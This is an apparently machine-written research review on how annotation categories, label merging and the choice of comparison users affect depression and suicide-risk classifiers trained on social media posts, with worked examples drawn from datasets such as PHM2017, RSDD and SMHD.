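The negatives for depression and heart attack also differ. About four fifths of the depression negatives are awareness posts, so the classifier mainly has to separate mentions of people who have depression from general talk about it. About four fifths of the heart attack negatives are non-health uses of the phrase, such as describing a shock at good news, so the classifier mainly has to separate literal from figurative language.

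Karisani and Agichtein trained and tested a separate classifier for each condition, so these differences were not mixed together in their results. They would matter to anyone who trained a single classifier on all six conditions or applied a classifier trained on one condition to another.

For depression, label errors may matter more than the decision to merge. If the annotators' 15% disagreement rate on positives held for depression, about 73 of the 485 depression positives would be open to dispute, twice the number of reports about others.

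### Four ways to use the categories

Once annotators have sorted the posts, researchers can use the categories in at least four ways:

- **Leave the difficult posts out.** Self-reports are the positives, and the negatives are ordinary posts that do not mention depression.
- **Merge the reports.** Self-reports and reports about others are both positives, and all other posts containing the word are negatives.
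- **Use the difficult posts as negatives.** Only self-reports are positives. Reports about others, awareness posts and non-health uses are all negatives.
- **Keep every category separate.** The classifier chooses among four labels instead of two.

The first three choices reward different behaviour. The table gives the F1 that a classifier would get if it perfectly applied one of three rules to posts with the same mix as the depression tweets in PHM2017.

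| Rule | Difficult posts left out | Reports merged | Difficult posts as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post contains "depression" | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| The post says that a particular person has depression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| The post says that the author has depression | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

If researchers leave the difficult posts out, all three rules get a perfect score, and a classifier can do the same by learning only the word "depression". Such a classifier would flag every depression tweet in PHM2017, although only 37% are self-reports. A real classifier might also learn first-person words, but the training data wouldn't require it to.

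Merging self-reports with reports about others, or using the difficult posts as negatives, makes the word alone a poor guide, so the classifier has to detect signs that somebody has the condition. But reports about others are so rare in this sample that the classifier gains little by identifying whether that person is the author. A rule that doesn't distinguish the author from other people loses only 0.04 when self-reports are the only positives.

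The result changes if researchers pool all six diseases. A rule that recognises only self-reports gets an F1 of 0.60 on the merged labels, and a rule that recognises any sufferer gets the same score when only self-reports count as positives. A pooled classifier would therefore benefit much more from learning who is ill.

No experiment has tested these calculations. Karisani and Agichtein trained classifiers only on the merged labels. Real classifiers also use cues that the three rules leave out, such as tone. Awareness posts often read like headlines, while many self-reports are informal and emotional. If a classifier learned this difference, it might miss someone who describes their own depression calmly and flag someone who is upset about a relative's depression.

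*A comprehensive empirical analysis on cross-domain semantic enrichment* (Farruque, Goebel and Zaïane, 2019) describes how Jamil and colleagues built the Bell Let's Talk dataset by filtering tweets from a 2015 Twitter campaign about mental health. They selected tweets that contained first-person pronouns and words such as "suffer" and "struggle". They used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share, to remove tweets about the campaign, mental health awareness and fundraising.

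From the remaining tweets, the team identified 30 users who disclosed their own depression and 30 who did not, and annotators labelled these users' tweets. So few tweets seemed depressive that the team also removed neutral tweets and counted a tweet as depressive if either of two annotators thought it was. The final dataset has 8,753 tweets, of which 706 (8%) are depressive.

Farruque and colleagues criticised the quality of these labels. Their sample of supposedly depressive tweets includes complaints about a streaming app and about a bad night's sleep before a gig. They found that first-person pronouns made up 7% of the words in the depressive tweets, compared with 13% in those of a more carefully annotated dataset. Awareness tweets had also been removed, so a classifier could not use them as examples of what to reject.

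### Whose illness do classifiers notice?

Research on suicide-related tweets gives some direct evidence of what classifiers learn from such categories. Liu, Homan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media*, gave 2,000 tweets to online workers, who chose among four labels:

- The author or the author's friend is at risk of suicide or in distress.
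- The author is offering support or helpful information.
- The author is reacting to news, a film or music about suicide.
- The author is using the words to describe something else.

Five workers labelled each tweet, and all five agreed on only 21% of them. One tweet described losing someone the author considered a brother, and the workers spread their five votes over all four labels. Two experts then labelled the tweets the workers had disagreed on, and agreed with each other moderately (kappa = 0.52).

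Liu and colleagues used the tweets about people at risk as positives and the other three categories as negatives. They trained five versions of a word-based classifier on different combinations of the workers' and experts' labels. In most versions, the words that counted most strongly towards a positive included "myself", "me" and "my". Those that counted towards a negative included "your", "he", "their" and "Williams", from news of the actor Robin Williams's death.

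The label covered tweets about friends at risk, but the classifier mainly learned to detect tweets by people who were themselves at risk. Tweets about friends were probably too rare to affect the training much, though the paper does not count them separately. If so, merging the two groups under one label does little to ensure that the classifier detects the rarer one. The same could happen with depression, where reports about others are also rare.

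*MATCHA* accepts reports about family members for ADHD and autism but not for depression, so it shows how language differs when more of the positives concern relatives. The researchers translated posts from forums about each condition into English and compared the pronouns with those in a control group. Among users with accepted disclosures, "I" was more common than in the control group by 7.5 percentage points for depression, 1.8 points for ADHD and 0.3 points for autism. "She" and "he" were also more common for ADHD and autism, but slightly less common for depression.

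The labelling rule is not the only likely cause, because parents probably write more of the posts in forums about ADHD and autism.

Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, kept the categories separate. They collected tweets by searching for suicidal phrases and for the names of people whose suicides had been in the news. They kept only tweets on which at least three of four annotators agreed.

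| Category | Share of tweets | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal intent | 13% | 0.69 |
| Campaigning | 5% | 0.63 |
| Flippant reference | 30% | 0.77 |
| Information or support | 6% | 0.56 |
| Memorial or condolence | 5% | 0.86 |
| Report of a suicide | 15% | 0.78 |
| None of these | 26% | 0.69 |

The classifier recognised 58 of the 78 tweets with possible suicidal intent. It mistook 15 of the other 20 for flippant references and none for reports, campaigns, support or memorials. It also did not mistake any reports, campaigns or offers of support for suicidal intent. The hard cases were jokes and exaggerations, in which people often use the same words about themselves as someone in danger might.

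The separation was less clear when Burnap and colleagues applied the classifier to tweets collected over 12 months. It confused possible intent with reports of suicide in 67 cases and with flippant references in 37. The reports of suicide in the original data may have been unusually easy to recognise because many of the tweets came from searches for the names of people who had died. The researchers removed the names, but other traces of the news stories about these deaths could have remained.

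The scores also suggest that a classifier can learn a small category if its language is distinctive. Memorials and campaigns were about equally rare, but the classifier was much better at recognising memorials. Reports about others might be harder to learn because "my sister has depression" closely resembles "I have depression". PHM2017 contains only about 36 tweets reporting someone else's depression, too few to test this reliably.

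### Jokes, exaggeration and metaphor

The non-health category in PHM2017 combines unrelated meanings of "depression" with exaggerations about a bad mood. *Improving Disease Detection from Social Media Text via Self-Augmentation and Contrastive Learning* (Khan, Dengel and Ahmed, 2024) reports that Biddle and colleagues later extended PHM2017 with ten more diseases and a separate label for figurative mentions.

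Khan and colleagues also describe the Reddit Health Mention Dataset, which Naseem and colleagues built from 10,015 posts about 15 diseases and symptoms, including depression. Its original labels distinguish personal, non-personal, figurative and hyperbolic mentions. The public version merges the last two, so its users cannot separate hyperbole, such as "this traffic gives me depression", from metaphor. Khan and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.81 on the three remaining categories with RoBERTa, a language model that researchers adapt to a task by training it on labelled examples. Their new training method improved the model's score by only about 0.006.

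Labelling all figurative posts as negative is risky when the aim is to find people in distress. *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of memes about suicide, labels both the severity of the suicidal content and any figurative language. Models underestimated severity more often when a meme contained figurative language, and most often when it contained metaphor. In one example, a model labelled the figurative language correctly but classified suicide planning as suicidal ideation, which is less severe.

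Memes combine pictures with text, so the size of this problem could differ in ordinary posts. Still, a person can joke about depression and also have it. Annotators can record both facts if they label figurative language separately from the author's condition, instead of having to choose between them under a single "non-health" label.

### From word lists to language models

Karisani and Agichtein built PHM2017 partly to test WESPAD, a classifier designed to learn from few positives. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. It then takes three main steps:

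1. It averages the embeddings of the words in a tweet and estimates from this average how likely the tweet is to be positive. It ignores estimates close to 50%, because positives and negatives with similar averages are hard to tell apart.
2. It divides tweets into groups with similar averages and lets the estimate count differently in each group.
3. It repeats the process with more weight on words that helped to separate positives from negatives in the training data.

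WESPAD combines the results with word pairs, grammatical patterns and information from the author's previous and next tweets. Its average F1 over the six conditions was 0.695, compared with 0.572 for a classifier that used only single words and word pairs. Most of the gain came from higher recall, which rose from 0.46 to 0.63. Removing the information from neighbouring tweets lowered the average F1 only slightly, to 0.687.

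For depression, WESPAD's F1 was 0.758, slightly below the 0.768 of a convolutional neural network, another common type of classifier at the time. WESPAD scored higher only on Alzheimer's disease (0.800), but the two scores are hard to compare because positives are more common among the depression tweets. Labeling every tweet positive would give an F1 of 0.57 for depression and 0.31 for Alzheimer's disease. WESPAD improved on this baseline less for depression than for any of the other five conditions.

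Newer work uses language models to identify the author's role directly. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into eleven yes-or-no questions. One is whether the author is describing their own mental state, nine cover the symptoms in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and the last is whether the tweet shows depression.

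The researchers used 3,132 tweets from an existing dataset, DepTweet, half of them labelled as depressed. Three psychology professionals and three trained graduate students answered the questions about the author and the symptoms. The researchers then gave five small open language models two worked examples, one of which used the word "depression" to refer to someone else.

Shao and colleagues scored five models on recognising when authors were describing themselves. Their micro-F1 scores, which for a yes-or-no question equal the share of correct answers, ranged from 81% to 85%. All five did worse than a program that always answered yes would have done. It would be right 86.6% of the time, because the annotators had answered yes for every depressed tweet and for 73% of the others.

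The annotations also provide a baseline for detecting depression. Flagging every tweet that contained a word such as "depressed" and that annotators had judged to be about its author would be right for 79% of tweets. The models scored between 78% and 87%, so most did modestly better. The best model answered all eleven questions correctly for only 39.5% of the tweets.

The models tended to classify a tweet as depressed if it contained a word for depression, and to miss depression expressed without one. Further training made the first error less common but the second more common. On the 1,082 tweets for which no model had answered all eleven questions correctly, one training method lowered the false-positive rate for tweets with depression words from 56% to 41%, but raised the false-negative rate for tweets without such words from 33% to 52%.

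A more capable model also had difficulty with ambiguous posts. Alqahtani, Salama and Diab (2026), in *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities*, used GPT-4.1 to find personal disclosures in communities for ADHD, bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder. They instructed the model to reject educational posts, professional advice, advertisements and any doubtful posts.

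Two people checked 200 tweets, and the researchers compared GPT-4.1's answers with the 192 on which both agreed. The model had a precision of 0.92, recall of 0.85 and F1 of 0.88. Kappa was 0.63 between the model and the people, compared with 0.91 between the two people. The model's scores imply that about 72% of the 192 tweets were positive, so calling them all positive would have given an F1 of about 0.84. When the model rejected a tweet without high confidence, human annotators agreed with it only 46% of the time.

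Alqahtani and colleagues gave the same instructions to a second model, Qwen3. The two models agreed closely (kappa 0.84), but Qwen3 agreed much less with the human annotators (0.33). Researchers who treat agreement between two language models as evidence that labels are correct could therefore be misled.

One instruction requires GPT-4.1 to label a tweet as a disclosure, whatever it contains, if the author's profile says that they have one of the conditions. In one worked example, an educational tweet about ADHD in children and adults counts as positive because the author's profile mentions a diagnosis. This rule helps to find people with the condition, which was the researchers' aim. But a post-level classifier trained on these labels would receive some educational posts as positives and others as negatives, and could not distinguish them without the profiles.

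*MATCHA*'s labelling model made mistakes on similar kinds of post. Three researchers checked 100 posts it had accepted and 100 it had rejected. They disagreed with 12 of the acceptances, mostly educational posts or posts for carers, especially about autism. They also found 18 genuine disclosures among the rejected posts, including some reports about family members that the rules should have accepted. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but researchers should check these kinds of post first.

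### Matching the labels to the purpose

The flu study supports merging self-reports with reports about others and removing awareness posts when the goal is to count cases. In PHM2017's depression tweets, including reports about others would raise the count by only about 8%, while leaving in awareness posts and non-health uses would make it two and a half times as large.

It is unclear whether tweets counted in this way would follow the true rate of depression. Flu comes in seasonal waves and usually passes quickly, whereas people can post about the same depression for years. When posts about others are included, one person can also be counted many times, particularly if that person is a celebrity. Lamb and colleagues' result is a reason to test merged labels for depression, but it does not show that they would work.

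A service that looks for authors who may need help has more reason to use only self-reports as positives and the other kinds of post as negatives. Burnap and colleagues' results suggest that those negatives should include plenty of jokes and exaggerations. The service also needs a way to deal with posts that belong in two categories. The invented tweet about a best friend's diagnosis, for example, reports both the friend's illness and the author's own distress. Asking separate questions about the illness and the author's feelings, similar to those that Shao and colleagues used, would record both.

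If a service can also reach people through their friends, reports about others are useful positives. Liu and colleagues mention that Facebook lets users report a threat to their own life or to a friend's. A worried friend may be the only person posting about the danger. The service would still need to know who is at risk, so giving reports about others their own label would be better than merging them with self-reports.

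Separate categories are also useful for studying public attention to an illness. Lamb and colleagues found that awareness tweets rose by 282% and infection tweets by 53% on the day in June 2009 when the World Health Organization declared swine flu a pandemic. A classifier with one label for everything about flu would have mixed a large rise in concern with a much smaller rise in reported illness.

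If annotators record the detailed categories, researchers can merge them later to suit each use. With a classifier that estimates a probability for each category, they can add the probabilities for self-reports and reports about others to count cases, or use the self-report probability alone to find authors who report their own depression. If annotators record only a merged label, someone will have to reread the posts to separate the categories.

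## Choosing people without depression for comparison

A classifier learns how two groups differ, so the negatives define its task as much as the positives do. Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

P(positive | posts) / P(negative | posts) = [P(posts | positive) / P(posts | negative)] × [P(positive) / P(negative)]

The first factor on the right compares how common such posts are in the two groups. Suppose 5% of the posts by people labelled as depressed mention football. The word is evidence against depression if 20% of the negatives' posts mention it, but evidence for depression if only 1% do, even though the depressed group's posts are the same in both cases.

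### Random users

The simplest comparison group is randomly chosen users, which Coppersmith and colleagues used in 2014. *Prompt-based mental health screening from social media text* (dos Santos and Paraboni, 2024) uses a more recent example, the Brazilian Twitter dataset SetembroBR. It contains 1,684 users who reported a depression diagnosis and 11,788 random controls, seven for each diagnosed user. For the diagnosed users, it keeps only tweets from before the diagnosis. Dos Santos and Paraboni describe the task as distinguishing the general population from people who will probably receive a diagnosis, rather than non-depressed from depressed people, because nobody in the data is guaranteed not to be depressed.

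Randomly chosen controls sometimes write about depression. dos Santos and Paraboni had GPT-3.5 rate 30,000 tweets for signs of depression or anxiety, then trained a smaller model on the ratings to label the rest. In the training data, 2.0% of the diagnosed users' tweets and 1.1% of the controls' tweets showed strong signs. Because controls far outnumbered diagnosed users, they wrote about 80% of these tweets. One such tweet is therefore weak evidence that its author belongs to the diagnosed group.

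Their classifier counted words separately in tweets with strong, moderate and few signs. It reached a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.66. These are probably averages over both groups, since 0.66 is not the harmonic mean of the precision and recall. A program that labeled everyone a control would get an average F1 of 0.47, so the classifier had learned something, but the task was hard.

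Choosing controls at random does not make the groups alike in age, interests or habits. *Semi-Supervised Approach to Monitoring Clinical Depressive Symptoms in Social Media* (2017) compared 2,000 Twitter users whose profile descriptions contained depression terms with 2,000 random users whose descriptions did not. Because this restriction covered only profile descriptions, the controls could still tweet about depression.

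### Users who never wrote "depress"

Shen, Jia and colleagues (2017) applied a stricter rule in *Depression Detection via Harvesting Social Media*, excluding anyone who had ever posted the string "depress". Their released dataset has 2,558 positives and 5,304 negatives, and Bucur and colleagues list it among the benchmarks for depression modelling.

For each user, the dataset includes an "anchor" tweet and other tweets posted within a month of it. For users labeled as depressed, the anchor is the tweet stating their diagnosis, which reveals the label because it contains "depress".

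Deleting the anchor tweets only partly solves the problem. Suppose 40% of the positives also wrote "depress" in another tweet. Because no negative has ever used the string, a program that flags everyone who used it would get a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57 without using any other sign of depression. To remove this clue, researchers have to delete every tweet that contains the string.

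Later papers on the dataset prepared it in different ways:

- Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Subgraph Network with Prompt Learning for Interpretable Depression Detection*, analysed tweets from the month before each anchor tweet. This leaves out the anchor tweet, but a positive could have mentioned depression earlier in the month.
- Zogan, Razzak and colleagues (2021), in *DepressionNet*, removed users with fewer than ten posts, more than 5,000 followers or tweets in other languages. Their description of the data mentions no removal of anchor tweets or of the string. They also gave their model counts of depression symptoms and antidepressants mentioned in the tweets.
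- *Cost-sensitive Boosting Pruning Trees for depression detection on Twitter* replaced the text with 38 measurements, such as emoji counts, posting times and topics. Individual words could influence the result only indirectly, mainly through the topics.

Zogan and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.912 on 2,159 depressed and 2,049 other users. If "depress" was still in the tweets, the score does not show how well the model would recognise someone who never uses the word. The measurements in the third paper gave 88% accuracy, which suggests the groups also differ in other ways. *Linguistic Indicators of Mental Health Status on Twitter* (2019) likewise found no significant drop in accuracy after removing tweets about mental health from Twitter data with self-reported diagnoses.

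Some of these other differences may have little to do with depression. Li and colleagues give the average number of posts per user in the three datasets they used:

| Dataset | Depressed users | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' Twitter data | 161 | 550 |
| SWDD, a Chinese dataset | 173 | 172 |
| eRisk25, from Reddit | 690 | 432 |

A classifier trained on the Twitter data could learn to associate posting less with depression. In eRisk25, depressed people post more than the comparison group, so the same rule would favor the wrong label.

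Shen and colleagues also took their positives from tweets posted between 2009 and 2016, but all their negatives from December 2016. Words about Christmas or that month's news could therefore help a classifier recognise the negatives.

### Users of unrelated forums

On Reddit, researchers can take controls from forums on other subjects. Hasan and Saquer (2026) did this for a dataset of 144,000 posts in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*. The positives came from forums about depression, ADHD, anxiety and other conditions, and the controls came from forums about politics, sports, cycling, travel, geopolitics and confidence. Hasan and Saquer excluded people who had posted in both kinds of forum.

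Posts from the mental health forums averaged 1,285 characters, compared with 852 for the control posts, and contained three times as many pronouns. Only 3% had a link, compared with 26% of the control posts. Hasan and Saquer interpret the forum posts as long personal accounts and the control posts as shorter, more factual messages.

Another of their datasets shows how much the contrast depends on the choice of negative examples. Its positive examples came from a forum about suicide, and many of its negative examples came from forums where people also discuss personal problems, including social anxiety and bipolar disorder. The word counts in the table are adjusted for post length.

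| | Mental health posts | Their controls | Suicidal posts | Their controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns per 1,000 characters | 28 | 14 | 31 | 31 |
| Verbs per 1,000 characters | 43 | 30 | 48 | 44 |
| Posts with a link | 3.0% | 26.1% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Best F1 | 0.995 | | 0.931 | |

When the negative examples are more personal, the two classes no longer differ in pronoun use and the F1 is lower. This is not a controlled experiment, because the positive examples also differ, but it suggests that a classifier can do well on the first dataset by recognising personal stories.

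Hasan and Saquer treat the high F1 scores as evidence that the datasets are reliable. Their models also reached a best F1 of 0.960 on forums left out of training, which is good evidence that the models can handle new topics. However, the new controls came from forums about travel and geopolitics, so a model that had learned to recognise personal stories would still do well.

In a third dataset, Hasan and Saquer compared vocabularies using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical word frequencies to 1 for no shared words. Posts about the six disorders differed from the controls by about 0.41 on average, but from each other by only 0.18 to 0.23. Much of the vocabulary that distinguishes depression posts from posts about politics or sport therefore also distinguishes posts about other disorders.

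*SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) describes an attempt to find a comparison group more similar to people with depression. The team compared r/depression with r/AdviceForTeens, where people also discuss sadness and friendship, and deleted the names of both forums from the text. This makes emotional language less useful for telling the groups apart, but it adds an age difference, so a classifier could treat words about school or parents as signs that someone isn't depressed. Some of the teenagers may also be depressed. Other researchers take their comparison group from forums about a different illness, such as breast cancer.

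### Matched users

Researchers can also match controls to the depressed users on traits such as estimated age and gender, as in the 2015 shared-task data. That dataset also contained at most about 3,000 tweets per person, which helped even out the number of tweets between the groups. In the version that *Identifying Depression on Twitter* (2016) used, depressed users had about 2,280 tweets each and controls about 2,180.

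The classifier with 38 measurements was 88% accurate on Shen and colleagues' data but only 71% accurate on the shared-task data. Matching may explain part of this drop. The shared-task data are also smaller and include a third group, people with PTSD, which probably made classification harder.

#### RSDD

Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017), in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, matched Reddit users on interests and activity to build RSDD. They selected the controls in four steps:

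1. They kept candidates who had never posted in a mental health forum or used a term related to depression or mental health.
2. They deleted all such posts from the diagnosed users' histories, so that these terms would not separate the groups.
3. They calculated what share of each person's posts went to each forum.
4. They gave each diagnosed user the 12 candidates with the most similar shares, considering only those whose number of posts was within 10% of the diagnosed user's.

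Step 2 avoids the problem in Shen and colleagues' data because it applies the same restriction to both groups. Step 4 measures similarity by the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of two people's posts that went to forum i. Suppose a diagnosed user divides their posts equally between gaming and cooking. A candidate with 60% of their posts in gaming and 40% in cooking is at a distance of 0.07. One who divides their posts equally between gaming and politics is at 0.71, and one who posts only in politics is at 1.

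RSDD contains 9,210 diagnosed users and 107,274 controls. The best classifier, a neural network that used up to 1,500 randomly chosen posts per user, had a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.65. Labelling every user as depressed would give an F1 of 0.15. The phrases that influenced the network most included "i'm so sorry", "my whole" and "sometimes i". The deletions in step 2 were meant to keep mentions of depression out of these phrases, and none of them contains one.

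The F1 of 0.65 on RSDD is much lower than DepressionNet's 0.912, but only 8% of the people in RSDD are positives, compared with 51% in Zogan and colleagues' data. The RSDD scores imply that the network flagged about 1.6% of the controls as depressed. With equal numbers of positives and controls, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.72, so the different proportions explain only part of the gap. DepressionNet was also a newer model, so the choice of controls may not explain all of the rest.

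#### SMHD

In *SMHD*, Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) extended the method to nine conditions. They again excluded controls who had ever used mental health terms, and they removed posts containing such terms from the diagnosed users' histories. They found that diagnosed users used these terms more often even in forums on general subjects, such as politics, so leaving the terms in would have helped the classifier identify those users from posts on almost any topic.

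The exclusion rule made controls hard to find, because people who write more are more likely to use a word that rules them out. If one post in 1,000 contains such a word, a person with 100 posts has about a 90% chance of never using one, but a person with 3,000 posts has about a 5% chance.

SMHD therefore used looser matching than RSDD. A control had to have posted in at least one of the same forums as the diagnosed user and have between half and twice as many posts. Even so, 16,542 of 36,948 diagnosed users had fewer than nine suitable controls, and Cohan and colleagues put these users in a separate dataset. The main dataset has 20,406 diagnosed users and 335,952 controls.

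Controls still wrote more posts than people with depression (an average of 310 each, compared with 162), but their posts were shorter (26 words and symbols, compared with 45). Cohan and colleagues suggest limiting the number and length of posts before training to remove these differences.

Differences in language were small. People with depression used more pronouns than controls, but only by 0.22 standard deviations. A simple neural network called FastText had the best F1 for depression, 0.54, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.45. A linear classifier had higher precision, 0.79, but lower recall, 0.40. Newer models might do better.

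### Matching on several characteristics at once

Exact matches become rare as the list of characteristics grows. A researcher may find many women aged 19, but few who also tweet 40 times a week and have similar interests. Propensity score matching, which Harrigian and Dredze recommended, replaces the list with a single number. Researchers calculate and use it as follows:

1. Choose characteristics that could separate the groups for reasons other than depression.
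2. Train a simple model to predict who is in the diagnosed group from these characteristics alone. Its prediction for each person is their propensity score.
3. Pair each diagnosed person with a control who has a similar score, and drop anyone without a close match.
4. Check that the characteristics now have similar averages in both groups.
5. Train the depression classifier on the posts of the people who remain.

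In this invented example, the score is higher for people who are younger or tweet more, and matched people's scores can differ by at most 0.05.

| Diagnosed person | Score | Closest control | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 19, 40 tweets a week | 0.62 | Dev, 24, 45 tweets a week | 0.60 | Keep both |
| Ben, 41, 12 tweets a week | 0.31 | Ella, 36, 9 tweets a week | 0.33 | Keep both |
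| Cara, 17, 200 tweets a week | 0.94 | None close enough | | Drop Cara |

Dev is five years older than Ana and Ella is five years younger than Ben, but these differences cancel out, so the average age is 30 in both groups. The average number of tweets is also close, at 26 and 27 a week. Propensity scores are meant to produce this kind of balance between groups, but they do not guarantee that the two people in each pair are alike.

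Matching cannot balance characteristics that researchers did not measure, such as willingness to discuss private matters. Matching on something that depression changes can also remove useful information. If depression keeps people awake, for example, matching on night-time posting would hide one of its effects. Dropping people like Cara also means the results may not apply to very active teenagers.

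### Undiagnosed people among the negatives

Some people in the comparison group will be depressed without having said so. Yates and colleagues cite an estimate that 7% of American adults had experienced major depression in 2014, and Harrigian and Dredze found strong evidence of depression in 4% of the comparison users they checked. When a classifier correctly flags one of these people, the result counts as a false positive.

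Suppose a test set contains 1,000 positives, all truly depressed, and 10,000 negatives. A classifier finds 600 of the positives and wrongly flags 2% of the people who are not depressed. If 7% of the negatives are hidden cases and the classifier finds 60% of them too, it flags 420 hidden cases and 186 other negatives. Then:

Measured precision = 600 / (600 + 420 + 186) = 50%

Actual precision = (600 + 420) / (600 + 420 + 186) = 85%

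The size of the error depends on how many hidden cases there are and how easily the classifier finds them:

| Hidden cases among negatives | Share of them flagged | Measured precision | Actual precision | Measured recall | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 75% | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| 3% | 60% | 62% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 7% | 60% | 50% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| 7% | 20% | 65% | 80% | 60% | 44% |

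Hidden cases make precision look worse than it is. They can also make recall look better, as in the last row, because the test does not count the hidden cases that the classifier misses.

The last row may be closer to reality for RSDD. Its test set has 3,070 diagnosed users and 35,775 controls, according to the dataset page from the Georgetown IR Lab. The best network's scores imply about 580 false positives. If 7% of the controls were depressed and the network found them as easily as the diagnosed users, these controls alone would have produced about 1,430 false positives. So either fewer than 3% of the controls were depressed, or the network was worse at finding depressed people who had never mentioned their mental health.

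Excluding people who write about depression probably lowers the number of hidden cases in the comparison group, but people who have depression and don't write about it remain.

### The case for random negatives

The people a screening tool assesses will differ in age, interests and how much they post, and some will write about depression without having it. A randomly chosen comparison group preserves this variety, while strict exclusion rules and matching remove much of it. If younger users are more likely to be depressed, a screening tool can reasonably take age into account, but training on age-matched groups gives a classifier no age difference to learn from.

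This is a good argument for testing on random users, provided that the test set also has a realistic share of depressed users. A classifier that detects 60% of depressed users and wrongly flags 2% of the others has a precision of 97% when half the users are depressed, but 69% when only 7% are.

The argument is weaker for training, because a classifier can learn any difference between the general population and people who announce a diagnosis, including a tendency to overshare. Matched controls are more useful for testing whether posts contain signs of depression beyond differences in age, interests and activity. Researchers can test the same classifier against both kinds of control. If it does much better against random users, it probably relies partly on the differences that matching removes.

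## Using other diseases as the comparison

A classifier trained on posts from a depression forum and a travel forum can score well by recognising people who write about their health, worry about it and ask strangers for support. Researchers can prevent this by taking the negative examples from posts about another illness. For example, people who have just learned they have breast cancer also disclose a diagnosis, and they may be frightened, sleep badly and want to know how others coped.

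Such other-disease negatives make the groups alike in disclosure, worry and the search for support. They can still differ in many other ways.

### Depression forums and breast cancer forums

In *The Psychology of Word Use in Depression Forums*, Ramirez-Esparza, Chung and colleagues (2008) studied how depressed people write by comparing depression forums with breast cancer forums. They reasoned that women in the breast cancer forums are not necessarily depressed but do write about their emotions and how the illness has affected their lives.

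The researchers collected 80 posts in English and 80 in Spanish from each kind of forum. Every post had at least 100 words and came from a different woman, who was writing about her own concerns and not about someone she knew. In the breast cancer group, they left out anyone who explicitly said she was experiencing depression. A program then counted the words in each post that belonged to certain categories.

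| Share of words | English, depression | English, breast cancer | Spanish, depression | Spanish, breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person singular ("I", "me", "my") | 12.24% | 4.03% | 9.30% | 5.03% |
| First person plural ("we", "our") | 0.18% | 0.72% | 0.22% | 1.02% |
| Positive emotion | 1.72% | 2.54% | 2.99% | 3.53% |
| Negative emotion | 3.34% | 1.18% | 3.64% | 1.93% |

All the differences are in the direction the researchers expected from earlier work on depression, although the Spanish difference in positive emotion did not reach their threshold for significance.

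The gap in "I" words is large, about 2.7 standard deviations in English. If the percentages in both groups followed bell curves with the reported means and spreads, a program that flagged every English post with more than about 8% of these words would be right 91% of the time. A similar rule would be right for about 80% of the Spanish posts.

Depression itself probably explains only a small part of this. In SMHD, people with depression used more pronouns than controls by just 0.22 standard deviations. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* cites meta-analyses that found a small association between "I" words and depression. It found no such association in its own Turkish-speaking sample, though Turkish speakers often drop the pronoun.

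The association also depends on what people are writing or talking about. In *Me, myself, and I*, patients with anorexia who had more symptoms of depression and anxiety used more "I" words when they recalled negative memories, but not when they recalled positive ones. The same pattern appeared in people without depression, but not in two samples of depressed patients. A depression forum is a place for people to describe their own bad experiences, which could raise the number of "I" words no matter who is writing.

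People may write different kinds of posts on breast cancer forums than on depression forums. *Systematic Review on Internet Support Groups (ISGs) and Depression (2)* describes a comparison in which members of an online depression group mostly gave each other emotional support, while members of a cancer group mostly exchanged information. According to the review, the depression group was also smaller and more homogeneous, which could explain the result. A later comparison covered three groups for each of eight conditions, but groups for the same condition varied so much that it was hard to draw conclusions about the conditions.

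Very large gaps also appear in comparisons beyond breast cancer. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, in *In an Absolute State*, analysed 63 forums and found that absolutist words, such as "always" and "completely", were more common in forums for anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts than in control forums, by more than three standard deviations.

### Differences that remain

Disease vocabulary is the most obvious remaining difference. Deleting "depression" and "breast cancer" leaves "chemo", "mastectomy", "antidepressant" and hundreds of other words that reveal the illness. *Ontology Driven Disease Incidence Detection on Twitter* (2016) suggests replacing specific words with shared concepts, so that "cough", "sneeze" and "eczema" all count as symptoms. This helps a program detect illness of any kind, but is less useful for telling depression from breast cancer. It would treat both "hopeless" and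 "lump" as symptoms, removing real signs of depression along with the shortcuts.

The choice of illness matters too. *How People Talk About Their Illness in Internet?* (Beléndez, Suriá and Ramírez-Esparza, 2004) compared 357 Spanish posts from forums for diabetes, leukaemia, psoriasis and hepatitis C. People in the diabetes forum referred to themselves most often, and those in the psoriasis forum used the fewest words for positive feelings. Posts in the leukaemia forum averaged 166 words, compared with 97 in the diabetes forum. The four groups did not differ in words for sadness or anxiety. Negatives taken from the leukaemia forum would therefore give a classifier different clues from those taken from the diabetes forum, although neither group was selected for depression.

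Age is harder to control because many posts do not mention it. Ramirez-Esparza and colleagues did not record it for their comparison, but they did for a second study of 404 English and 400 Spanish posts from depression forums. Only 22 of the English writers and 26 of the Spanish writers were over 45. Breast cancer mostly affects women in middle age and later, so its forums probably attract older writers than depression forums do. School was a recurring theme in the depression posts in both languages, so a classifier could use words about school to recognise the younger group without learning anything about depression.

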